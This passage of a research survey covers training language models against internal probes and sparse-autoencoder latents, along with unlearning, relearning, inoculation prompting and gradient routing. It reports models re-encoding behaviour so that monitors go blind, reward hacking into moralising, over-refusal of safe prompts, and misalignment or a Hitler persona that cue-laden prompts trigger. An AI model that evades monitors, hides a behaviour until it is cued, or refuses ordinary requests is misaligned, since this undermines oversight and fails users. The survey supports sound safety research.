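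When the score is only a reward, training treats it as a fixed number and directly changes only p. When a gradient passes through the score, training also pushes directly on s. The gradient is far more detailed than a reward because it specifies how to change each number in the activation, while a reward rates a response or token with a single number.

Using the score as a reward doesn't protect the detector completely. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so training the model to write differently also shifts its activations. A developer can have a frozen model read the text and calculate the score, so that training can't change the score of a given text. But the trained model's activations can still drift, and a detector that reads them may lose some accuracy.

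### Harmful answers

In the harmfulness experiments, the internal score was the entire reward, so the model had no separate task. The setting comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trained models using only probes as the signal for good behaviour. That study passed the gradient through the probe and retrained the probe after each update. Behaviour improved, and a linear probe could still detect the unwanted property.

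Fel and colleagues compared this probe loss with a difference-of-means reward read from a frozen copy of the original model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had already been removed. Another training term kept the outputs close to those of a teacher model.

The table gives results after at most 50 updates. A judge scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. For the second harmfulness column, each answer began with prewritten words agreeing to the harmful request.

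| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after an agreeing opening | Safe prompts answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, probe loss | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, score as reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.52 |
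| Llama, score as reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers, including those that began by agreeing, and largely preserved the original probe. But the models refused 14–20% of safe prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2–10% under the probe loss.

That figure probably understates the problem, because Fel and colleagues used these safe prompts to help choose which version of each model to report. One condition was that the version answer at least 80% of them, which Mistral only just did. Mistral failed to answer 33% of similar prompts that played no part in the choice, up from 9% before training, and Llama failed to answer 19%, up from 11%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

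A further experiment supports the explanation of why detectors fail. Fel and colleagues started with an objective that could change only the probabilities of the generated tokens, then added a gradient through a probe on the model's own activations. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

The probe loss also depends on retraining the probe regularly. With a fixed probe, harmfulness fell only to 0.53–0.62 after 50 updates. With a retrained probe and the same penalty strength, it fell to 0.05–0.07, although by then the models answered only 36–52% of the safe prompts. The table's probe-loss rows come from versions that met the 80% condition. A model can more easily lower the penalty from a fixed probe by moving its activations, without changing its answers much.

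### What longer reinforcement learning did

Fel and colleagues continued the reward runs for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probes still had an AUROC of about 0.85. By these two measures, the models looked as good as before.

The models' answers had become nearly useless. Replies to harmful requests ran to the maximum length the researchers allowed and consisted of moralising or strings of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer and that everyone should do what is right. The models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts.

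Training could not change the score the frozen copy gave a particular text, so it could improve the reward only by making the model write text that scored better. The frozen copy gave low harmfulness scores to moralising and repeated refusals, and the reward did not count usefulness. The term meant to keep outputs close to the teacher's was too weak to stop the model from shifting towards such responses.

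Long training with the probe loss damaged both the text and the detector. After 400 updates, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The activations had also grown much larger. The penalty skipped any token whose activation was more than twice the typical length, so the probe loss could fall simply because fewer tokens were penalised.

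### The behaviour and its representation can change separately

In the financial case, the behaviour returned while the penalty on the original latents stayed near zero, so a developer who monitored only that penalty would have seen no warning. In the Countdown case, the original detector became almost useless when gradients passed through the score, but the model still did not cheat.

A detector can keep working even when the concept's direction moves a lot. In Mistral, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen-copy reward, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. This can happen because the direction in which activations move when a concept changes can differ from the direction that detects the concept best. For example, suppose harmful answers initially differ from safe ones by (1, 0), and training changes this difference to (1, 1.2),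 a rotation of about 50 degrees. A probe that uses only the first coordinate still separates the two groups by the same amount.

A developer therefore needs to test the behaviour directly, on prompts outside the training data, and test the detector separately. The developer also needs to read some of the answers, as the example of the moralising models shows.

### Why the behaviour returned in only one case

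The table compares the conditions in the four experiments.

| Behaviour | Length of training | What the constraint covered | Did training still reward the behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Two epochs, about 185 updates | 20 fixed latents at one layer | Probably, a little | Returned to about 32% |
| Sycophancy | One epoch, 975 updates | One direction at one layer | Apparently very little | Stayed near its earlier level |
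| Cheating at Countdown | 150 updates | Any response with a high internal score | Only until the model learned the honest method | Almost disappeared |
| Harmful answers | 50 updates, then up to 1,000 | Any response with a high internal score | No | Stayed rare, but answers became useless |

The number of updates doesn't explain the pattern, because the sycophancy run had about five times as many as the financial run. But the sycophancy run used a much lower learning rate (0.000001 compared with 0.0000375), and re-encoding is slower at lower learning rates. The financial run also repeated its examples, while the sycophancy run saw each pair once. These results don't show that the reliance penalty would remain effective over several epochs.

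Coverage probably matters, since penalising more latents helped in the financial case. A score on the whole response has broader coverage, because it applies to any internal route that leads to text the scorer detects. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the sycophancy penalty worked with a single direction, even when Fel and colleagues kept that direction fixed during training.

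The results best fit the explanation that the behaviour returns when training still rewards it. The sycophancy model reached almost the usual training loss without becoming more sycophantic, so little error remained to push it towards sycophancy. In Countdown, the honest method eventually earned as much reward as cheating. Only the financial data give evidence that the unwanted behaviour still lowers the loss after the model has learned its task.

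The four experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, especially since the evidence about the financial data comes from a separate study that did not use latent blocking. Fel and colleagues leave the effect of training length to future work. They expect some forms of re-encoding to develop slowly, so a short run could look safe only because it ended before re-encoding appeared.

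## Whether the behaviour returns after later fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune an open model after its release, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones. By then the developer's penalty or projection no longer applies, so training can change the weights freely. If the unwanted behaviour comes back at this stage, researchers call it relearning.

When a model relearns a fact it was made to forget, the data that caused the relearning helps show whether the fact was still in the weights. Suppose a developer has made a model forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the model gives the right year after being trained on that fact, it may simply have learned it again. If it gives the right year after being trained on other dates the developer removed, the information was probably still in the weights. If it does so after being trained on conversations about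 cooking, the developer had barely suppressed the information, and a customer could restore it by accident.

A fast return suggests that the model kept some of what produced the behaviour, but the speed has to be compared with how quickly a similar model that never had the behaviour learns it. Suppose the treated model regains the behaviour in 50 training steps. If the other model takes 500 steps, the treated model must have had a head start. If both take 50, the behaviour is easy to learn, and its fast return doesn't show that the treated model kept anything.

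The comparison with an ordinary model matters even more for misalignment than for facts, because related data can teach misalignment from scratch. Training on bad medical advice makes an ordinary chat model broadly misaligned, so it would probably do the same to a model whose developer had prevented misalignment during training on financial data. The result would be informative only if that model became misaligned faster or slower than the ordinary one.

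### What took over from pruned neurons

In the pruning experiment described earlier, Lo and colleagues found that DistilBERT regained almost all of its ability to label names within two epochs of retraining. Six more epochs raised its F1 score only from 0.915 to 0.928.

The recovery seems fast, but the original model had learned the task in only three epochs of fine-tuning. A fairer test would be to remove the same neurons from a model that had never learned to label names, then train it for two epochs. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the task the pruned model retained and how much it relearned.

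Lo and colleagues compared targeted pruning with random pruning in DistilGPT2, another small language model. Removing the half of the neurons ranked most important for place names lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385. Removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, and recovery took longer. The larger drop from random pruning suggests that the top-ranked neurons were not the ones most important to this model's performance. The DistilBERT result is better evidence that pruning removed something important.

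In DistilBERT, the concept of place names moved towards the middle of the network. The last of the six layers had 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names before pruning and 9% after retraining, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. These shares are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly across the layers, and the final layer's share rose from about 1% to 11%. The DistilGPT2 figures are less reliable because Lo and colleagues give two very different shares for the last layer of the unpruned model, 26% and 7%.

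The neurons that took over often mixed old and new concepts. One neuron in DistilBERT's fifth layer originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus" were among the words it responded to most. After eight epochs, it responded most to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" from the original list. It had come to detect places and nationalities while keeping part of its earlier role.

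Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over because they already represented something similar, as "Egyptian" is close to a place name. In DistilBERT, neurons that strongly relearned the concept tended to have had related meanings before, but they varied widely, and the researchers warn against drawing a firm link. If the suggestion is right, a developer could monitor the neurons closest in meaning to the ones removed. Pruning those neurons too would cause more damage, since each also has its own function.

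### Retraining on other removed facts

Much of the evidence on relearning comes from research on unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids reteaching the model the answers it is tested on. They trained a model to unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were meant to be independent, so that knowing some would not help the model guess the others.

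Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three datasets contained knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about dangerous subjects. For each, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions.

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while keeping its error low on other text. RMU disturbs the activations at certain layers when the model processes unwanted material, which makes it the closest of the three to silencing components. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

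Their main measure is the recovery rate:

(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so most of the information was still in the weights. In one test of RMU, accuracy on the removed dates came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

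The results were different for facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so a rate below 35% could mean that almost nothing was left to recover.

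A low recovery rate could also mean that retraining failed to uncover hidden facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving some of the answers. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%. The test can therefore expose hidden facts, though it might miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place.

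One explanation of emergent misalignment given earlier is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learned in its original training. If so, the persona may be as hard to remove as the old facts. The habit of using it in ordinary answers is recent, so it may be easier to remove. This is only an analogy, because Deeb and Roger tested facts rather than personas, and used only one set of recently learned facts.

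### Can unrelated data bring it back?

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two models, each with three billion parameters, to unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. They then retrained each model on either related data (10% of the forgotten facts) or unrelated data (1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers).

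The table gives accuracy on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 92% to 0% for Llama and from 79% to 0% for Qwen. Gradient ascent raises the error on the unwanted facts, and NPO is a form of preference training that makes the unwanted answers less likely.

| Unlearning method | Llama, after some forgotten facts | Llama, after Alpaca | Qwen, after some forgotten facts | Qwen, after Alpaca |
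|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that even harmless training brings forgotten knowledge back. Most of their Alpaca results are weak evidence for this, because guessing alone would score about 33%. A model that scores 0% must be avoiding the right answers, and if training on Alpaca stopped this avoidance, the score would rise even if the model no longer knew the facts. Qwen's 64% after gradient ascent and then Alpaca training is too high for guessing. However, that model had also lost about half its accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep, so training on Alpaca may have restored the forgotten facts by repairing general damage.

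Yang and colleagues also examined how the facts had disappeared. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means it opposes it. Unlearning mostly strengthened the opposition and left much of the support in place. For example, if support fell from 5 to 4.5 while opposition rose from 1 to 5, the answer would disappear, but later training that weakened the opposition could bring it back without rebuilding the support.

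Pruning instead removes components that support the behaviour. The effect of latent blocking is less clear. The penalty stops some features from strengthening, but training can still reduce misaligned answers by building up other parts of the model that oppose them, and later fine-tuning might weaken that opposition.

Whether fine-tuning data are unrelated to the removed behaviour may depend as much on their form as on their topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure does more than a similar topic to bring back forgotten content, apparently because it restores the templates the model used when giving that content. A developer who tests only with data on the same topic could therefore miss the data most likely to bring the behaviour back.

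### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Even if suppression leaves a representation intact, continued training might eventually destroy it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these synonyms.

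The models soon stopped producing the deleted synonyms but could still process them as input. When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted synonym in the input with a deleted one, the model's internal representation hardly changed, and the model still predicted the rest of the sequence correctly. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If the training data keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves about ηt in t steps, so moving a distance d takes about d/η steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t, so moving the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps.

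For example, if d is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a steady push takes 100 steps and random drift takes 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.0001, these rise to 1,000 and a million. Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates. The time until the deleted synonyms disappeared from the output grew in proportion to 1/η, and the time until their representations decayed grew in proportion to 1/η². When they prevented training from further suppressing synonyms that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

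Developers often fine-tune large models briefly and at low learning rates, which by this reasoning is far more likely to suppress a behaviour than to erase the representations that support it. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights back towards their original values could preserve these representations indefinitely while the output stayed suppressed. A developer who keeps a model close to the original to protect its other abilities may therefore also preserve its ability to produce the unwanted behaviour.

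Relearning followed the same two stages, though this experiment used only one run. Luo and colleagues retrained the models on the full grammar and compared them with a new network trained from random weights. When retraining began during the long period in which the output was suppressed but the representations were intact, the models learned three of the grammar's four levels much faster than the new network. When it began after the representations had decayed, the models were faster only at the top level and slower at the other three.

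Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model has lost the information. At the lowest level of the grammar, the fine-tuned models always learned more slowly than the new network because they first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also took longer the more fine-tuning a model had had, even when a probe could read the representations almost perfectly.

Luo and colleagues found a similar separation with real text. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after that. When they reintroduced French after 100 steps of English, the model recovered almost at once. When they waited 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever seen English.

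That English-only model is the right comparison for testing whether any French remained. A network starting from random weights learned French even more slowly, because knowing English helps a model learn French. Anyone who compared the fine-tuned model only with the random network would have mistaken that benefit for leftover knowledge of French.

The evidence is weaker in larger models. Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen coding models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only one style of indentation or text formatting. They saw the two timescales in some cases but not others.

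### Restoring a feature without retraining

Researchers can also look for hidden information by directly reversing part of the suppression. Samanta and colleagues did this in the autoencoder described earlier, which compresses 16 features into four numbers and then rebuilds them. They trained it to stop outputting feature B while keeping the encoder, which does the compressing, fixed.

The network computes a score for B, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the score is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. If training lowers the bias to −1, both outputs are 0, although the scores still differ. Restoring the old bias brings back the outputs of 0.4 and 0.

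Across 100 networks, the AUROC for detecting B was 0.505 after suppression, which is close to guessing. Restoring the one saved bias raised it to 0.815, a partial recovery. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. This repair requires the old bias, which an outsider would not normally have.

Restoring the bias failed when the encoder could change during suppression. The AUROC was 0.501 when the encoder learned as fast as the rest of the network. B's contribution to the four compressed numbers had shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size, so restoring the bias revealed almost no difference in the scores.

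The other features caused most of this shrinkage. They share the four numbers with B, so B disturbs their outputs whenever it is present, and training can reduce that error by shrinking B's contribution. To confirm this, Samanta and colleagues took networks that already suppressed B and trained them only on the other 15 outputs. B's contribution shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, its contribution did not shrink.

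Even then, a faint trace of B remained. A linear probe performed close to chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers reduced the 0.72 to about 0.5. Samanta and colleagues did not test whether the remaining trace would speed up relearning.

This result is more encouraging for a developer than the random drift in Luo's models, because here ordinary training wore away the suppressed feature. But this network had to fit 16 unrelated features into four numbers, so B interfered with the rest. Large models have more room for features, and many unwanted behaviours depend on concepts that other tasks need. For instance, a model uses its knowledge of poisons to give safety advice, so training on other tasks may preserve that knowledge.

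In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the restoration idea to larger networks. They took ViT-B/16, an image model pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on two sets of ten classes. They then used 12 methods to make it forget one class from each set, birds from the first and gas pumps from the second.

An SAE identified 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to gas pumps. For each feature, Jang and colleagues replaced the unlearned model's value, h_unl, with

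h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl),

where h_orig is the original model's value for the same image. They then let the unlearned model's remaining layers classify the image. At layer 10, restoring these features brought accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% for eight of the 12 methods, and the same eight passed that level on both sets. Several had scored 0% before restoration and reached 100% after it.

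Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress information rather than delete it, but their test is somewhat indirect. They set α to 10, which adds ten times the difference between the original and unlearned values, whereas an α of 1 would restore the original value exactly. The restored signal also comes from the original model, so a high score shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still use bird features, but the earlier layers may no longer produce them.

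The same problem affects EU-K, a method that resets some layers and produced the clearest apparent deletion. It stayed at 0% wherever Jang and colleagues restored the features, but its new layers may be unable to use the old bird features even if earlier layers still produce them.

One of the 12 methods was to fine-tune the original pretrained model again without the forgotten class, birds. Restoration raised this model's accuracy on birds from 0% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the layer. Pretraining had already given the model general features that are useful for recognising birds, so it can't serve as an example of a model that never had the information.

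### Misbehaviour that ordinary prompts miss

A behaviour can also seem to be gone because the tests don't include the prompts that trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on bad examples and tried several ways of preventing or repairing the broad misalignment. They asked the models the usual test questions both in their ordinary form and with a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

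| Model and training | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in harmless data hid the misalignment but did not remove it, probably because the model can fit all its examples by writing insecure code when a prompt looks like programming and being helpful otherwise. The misalignment would then spread only to prompts that look like programming.

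Later training on harmless data worked much better. About ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. Still, these answers are a reason for caution about the earlier finding that 200 benign examples fully repaired an insecure-code model, because that model might also have failed on prompts that resembled code.

The last row complicates the earlier argument that misalignment depends on the intent implied by the training data. With a cue about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 trained on legitimate requests for insecure code became misaligned, though GPT-4o hardly did (0.3%).

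Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the formatting of those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases.

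None of these interventions silences an internal component, so the results don't show that silenced models have the same weakness, but they do show that the usual tests could miss it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested latent blocking with general prompts, which would not reveal misalignment that appears only when a question resembles a request for financial advice. A suitable test would put an unrelated question, such as how to treat a difficult colleague, into the format of the financial examples.

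Latent blocking may do better than data mixing here because the penalty applies while the model answers the bad financial examples, which is the context that would serve as a cue. The training data also contain no harmless examples that could teach the model when to behave well. But if training creates a route around the blocked latents, that route could also depend on context.

Preventative steering has more in common with inoculation prompting. Both supply the unwanted trait from outside during training and stop supplying it afterwards, so the model may learn to behave badly only when something similar is present. With preventative steering, the trigger would be an activation pattern rather than a phrase. A prompt that produces a similar pattern might bring the trait back, but this is speculation.

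### After latent blocking or preventative steering ends

None of the studies described here tests further fine-tuning after latent blocking or preventative steering has ended, though such a test may exist elsewhere. Misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, but they kept the penalty in force, so those runs do not show what happens in later fine-tuning without it. Orgad and colleagues came closer to such a test by pruning before training on bad advice. Their success suggests that this kind of removal can survive some later training on harmful data.

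The natural comparison for latent blocking is the original Llama model, which reached 40% misaligned answers after one epoch without a penalty. If a model trained with latent blocking also reached 40% after one more epoch without the penalty, its protection would have ended, but there would be no sign of hidden misalignment. A faster rise would suggest that the misalignment had partly formed during the first round. A slower rise is also possible, because the model already gives bad financial advice and the examples would produce less error.

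The arithmetic given earlier leads to a clearer prediction for preventative steering, which should offer little protection if someone trains again on the same data without the added vector. In the first round, the vector supplies the trait, so it leaves no gap for the weights to fill. Without the vector, the gap returns and the weights learn the trait.

Ordinary chat data would create no such gap. If fine-tuning on it made a model trained with either method more misaligned, but did not do the same to the original model, that would be strong evidence that the method had only hidden the behaviour.

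## Designs that reduce damage or make removal last

In the earlier experiments on latent blocking, strong penalties made some answers incoherent, and misalignment returned over several epochs. The method also doesn't prevent someone from training the behaviour back in later. Researchers have tried different remedies for each problem, and some of the remedies for relearning don't silence a chosen component.

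### Closing the ways around a penalty

A developer can freeze the later layers so that they can't learn to work around the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after the blocked one, one epoch of latent blocking cut misalignment to 3% without the incoherence that strong penalties otherwise caused. This is probably because the frozen layers still process activations as they did in the original model, so the first 20 layers have to learn the bad advice in a form that the frozen layers can turn into coherent text.

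Freezing also worked when the financial latents were reused on six other kinds of bad data. It adds no computation, but 12 of the model's 32 layers can no longer learn anything. The model could learn to give bad financial advice without those layers, but it might need them for a task that requires a larger change, such as learning a new language. Freezing didn't stop misalignment from returning over several epochs of training either.

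That return seems to come mainly from features that the 20 latents missed, so the obvious remedy is to penalise more latents. The penalty on each one then has to be weaker, because the penalties add up. If each latent is 0.1 above its original value, 20 latents give a total penalty of 20 × 0.1² = 0.2, and 100 latents give 1.0. With the same λ, the larger set can push on the shared weights up to five times as hard. This fits the instability that Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw with large sets, which worked best at lower values of λ.

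With their best set, which had 42 latents, and λ = 10,000, the models even became 25–40% better at the narrow task than after ordinary fine-tuning, though the figures differ between parts of their paper. The improvement may come partly from averaging relative changes. A domain that goes from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, which can outweigh small losses elsewhere.

A developer could keep recalculating the target during training instead of adding latents. Fel and colleagues did this, and it worked on Waterbirds but failed in their toy network.

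### Protecting the intended task

Latent blocking has several competitors that also try to let a model learn a narrow task without the broad misalignment. The simplest is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model's output probabilities and the original's:

L_total = L_SFT + λ_KL D_KL.

This penalty doesn't distinguish between wanted and unwanted changes. If the original model assigns a 1% probability to a piece of bad financial advice and the training data push it to 90%, the penalty resists that change as well as any broader one.

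The other main competing methods are preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared all these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging over six kinds of bad data. At similar performance on the narrow task, latent blocking reduced misalignment more than the KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting or steering at inference. The result held when they counted incoherent answers as failures as well as misaligned ones. But latent blocking is their own method, and a rival method can look worse if it is tuned less carefully.

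Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, provide an independent comparison, though without latent blocking. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Besides the methods above, they tried mixing in ordinary chat examples equal to 5% of the training data, chosen either at random or by a score:

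(loss in misaligned models − loss in the aligned model) / (loss in the aligned model).

An example with an average loss of 1.5 in misaligned models and 1.0 in the aligned one scores 0.5, which is the difference divided by the aligned model's loss. The researchers added a small constant to the denominator to keep very low losses from distorting the score. A high score means becoming misaligned would make the model much worse at predicting the example, so training on it pushes against misalignment. The researchers used misaligned models trained on other datasets, as a company would have to when a customer brings new data. They also removed refusals, which had tended to make the model's answers to general questions incoherent.

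The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. Higher is better in the last column because the model is supposed to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
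| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Selected chat data gave the best balance. Preventative steering suppressed slightly more misalignment, but its effect on the narrow task depended heavily on the data. Insecure code stayed at about 51%, while bad legal advice fell from 23% to 4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.0% can't be distinguished from noise.

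The KL penalty impaired learning most clearly on a harmless task, in which Kaczér and colleagues taught the model algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, but accuracy was only 0–1% with the KL penalty. The other methods had little effect on accuracy. The KL penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. It seems to be most damaging when the right answer is one the original model would confidently reject.

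Preventative steering interfered with reinforcement learning. Without it, training raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil direction added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. A steered model may write too few correct responses to learn from. Inoculation prompting and mixing in chat data did not interfere with learning.

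### Why the rankings differ

In 2026, researchers directly compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, using supervised fine-tuning on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and favoured steering. On mathematics data that taught a model to accept a user's answer, steering left less sycophancy than inoculation and did not make the model worse at mathematics. Both methods eliminated emergent misalignment in two other tests, but ordinary fine-tuning had produced only 1.4% and 2.6% misaligned answers there, on just eight questions, so those tests provide little basis for comparing the methods.

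In that mathematics test, the wanted skill was separate from the unwanted trait, so a method that suppressed all sycophancy would have scored perfectly. When the narrow task is giving bad legal advice, the skill and the trait overlap, so suppressing the trait completely counts as damage. This is why preventative steering looks worse in the results of Kaczér and colleagues.

The instruction also matters for inoculation prompting. Kaczér and colleagues used the general "evil" instruction, which did little for the 7-billion-parameter model but worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used 64 wordings that described the risky advice in the training data, on a 120-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompting was the strongest method they tested. A larger model may connect a general instruction with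 the data more easily, but the wording and the model both changed, so these results can't separate their effects.

None of these comparisons tested the two best-performing methods, latent blocking and selected chat data, against each other. Chat data is much easier to use because it needs no SAE or search for latents. But it has the weakness described earlier, where mixing in harmless examples hid misalignment that came back when prompts resembled the training data. Kaczér and colleagues asked general questions and questions from the training domain, but not unrelated questions containing a cue from the training data.

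O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix the same weakness in inoculation prompting, that users' prompts may share the meaning of an ordinary instruction, by inventing a new token to use instead. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly when this token is present and behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. Misalignment on questions outside the training domain was 17%, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

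Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts still increased misalignment, even without the token. The method also did worse than ordinary inoculation prompting, and its good results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

### Routing a behaviour into weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets a model learn something unwanted but controls which weights are updated, whereas the methods so far try to prevent the learning. The developer reserves a small set of weights, allows unwanted examples to update only those weights, and deletes them after training.

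Suppose a model's ability in biology is the sum of two weights, r and f, which both start at 0, and that predicting biology text well requires a sum of 1. Ordinary training raises both to 0.5, so deleting f would leave half the ability. If training instead sets r's gradient to zero on biology text, f alone rises to 1, and deleting it removes all of the ability.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied this to a 254-million-parameter model trained from scratch on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights.

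After deleting the reserved weights, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text. They counted how much biology text it needed to predict biology as well as a model trained normally on everything:

- RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, held out for 13 million tokens.
- Removing the biology articles before training held out for 85 million.
- Gradient routing held out for 92 million, as did removing the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

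Part of this resistance may arise because the routed model is slightly weaker in general. It needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

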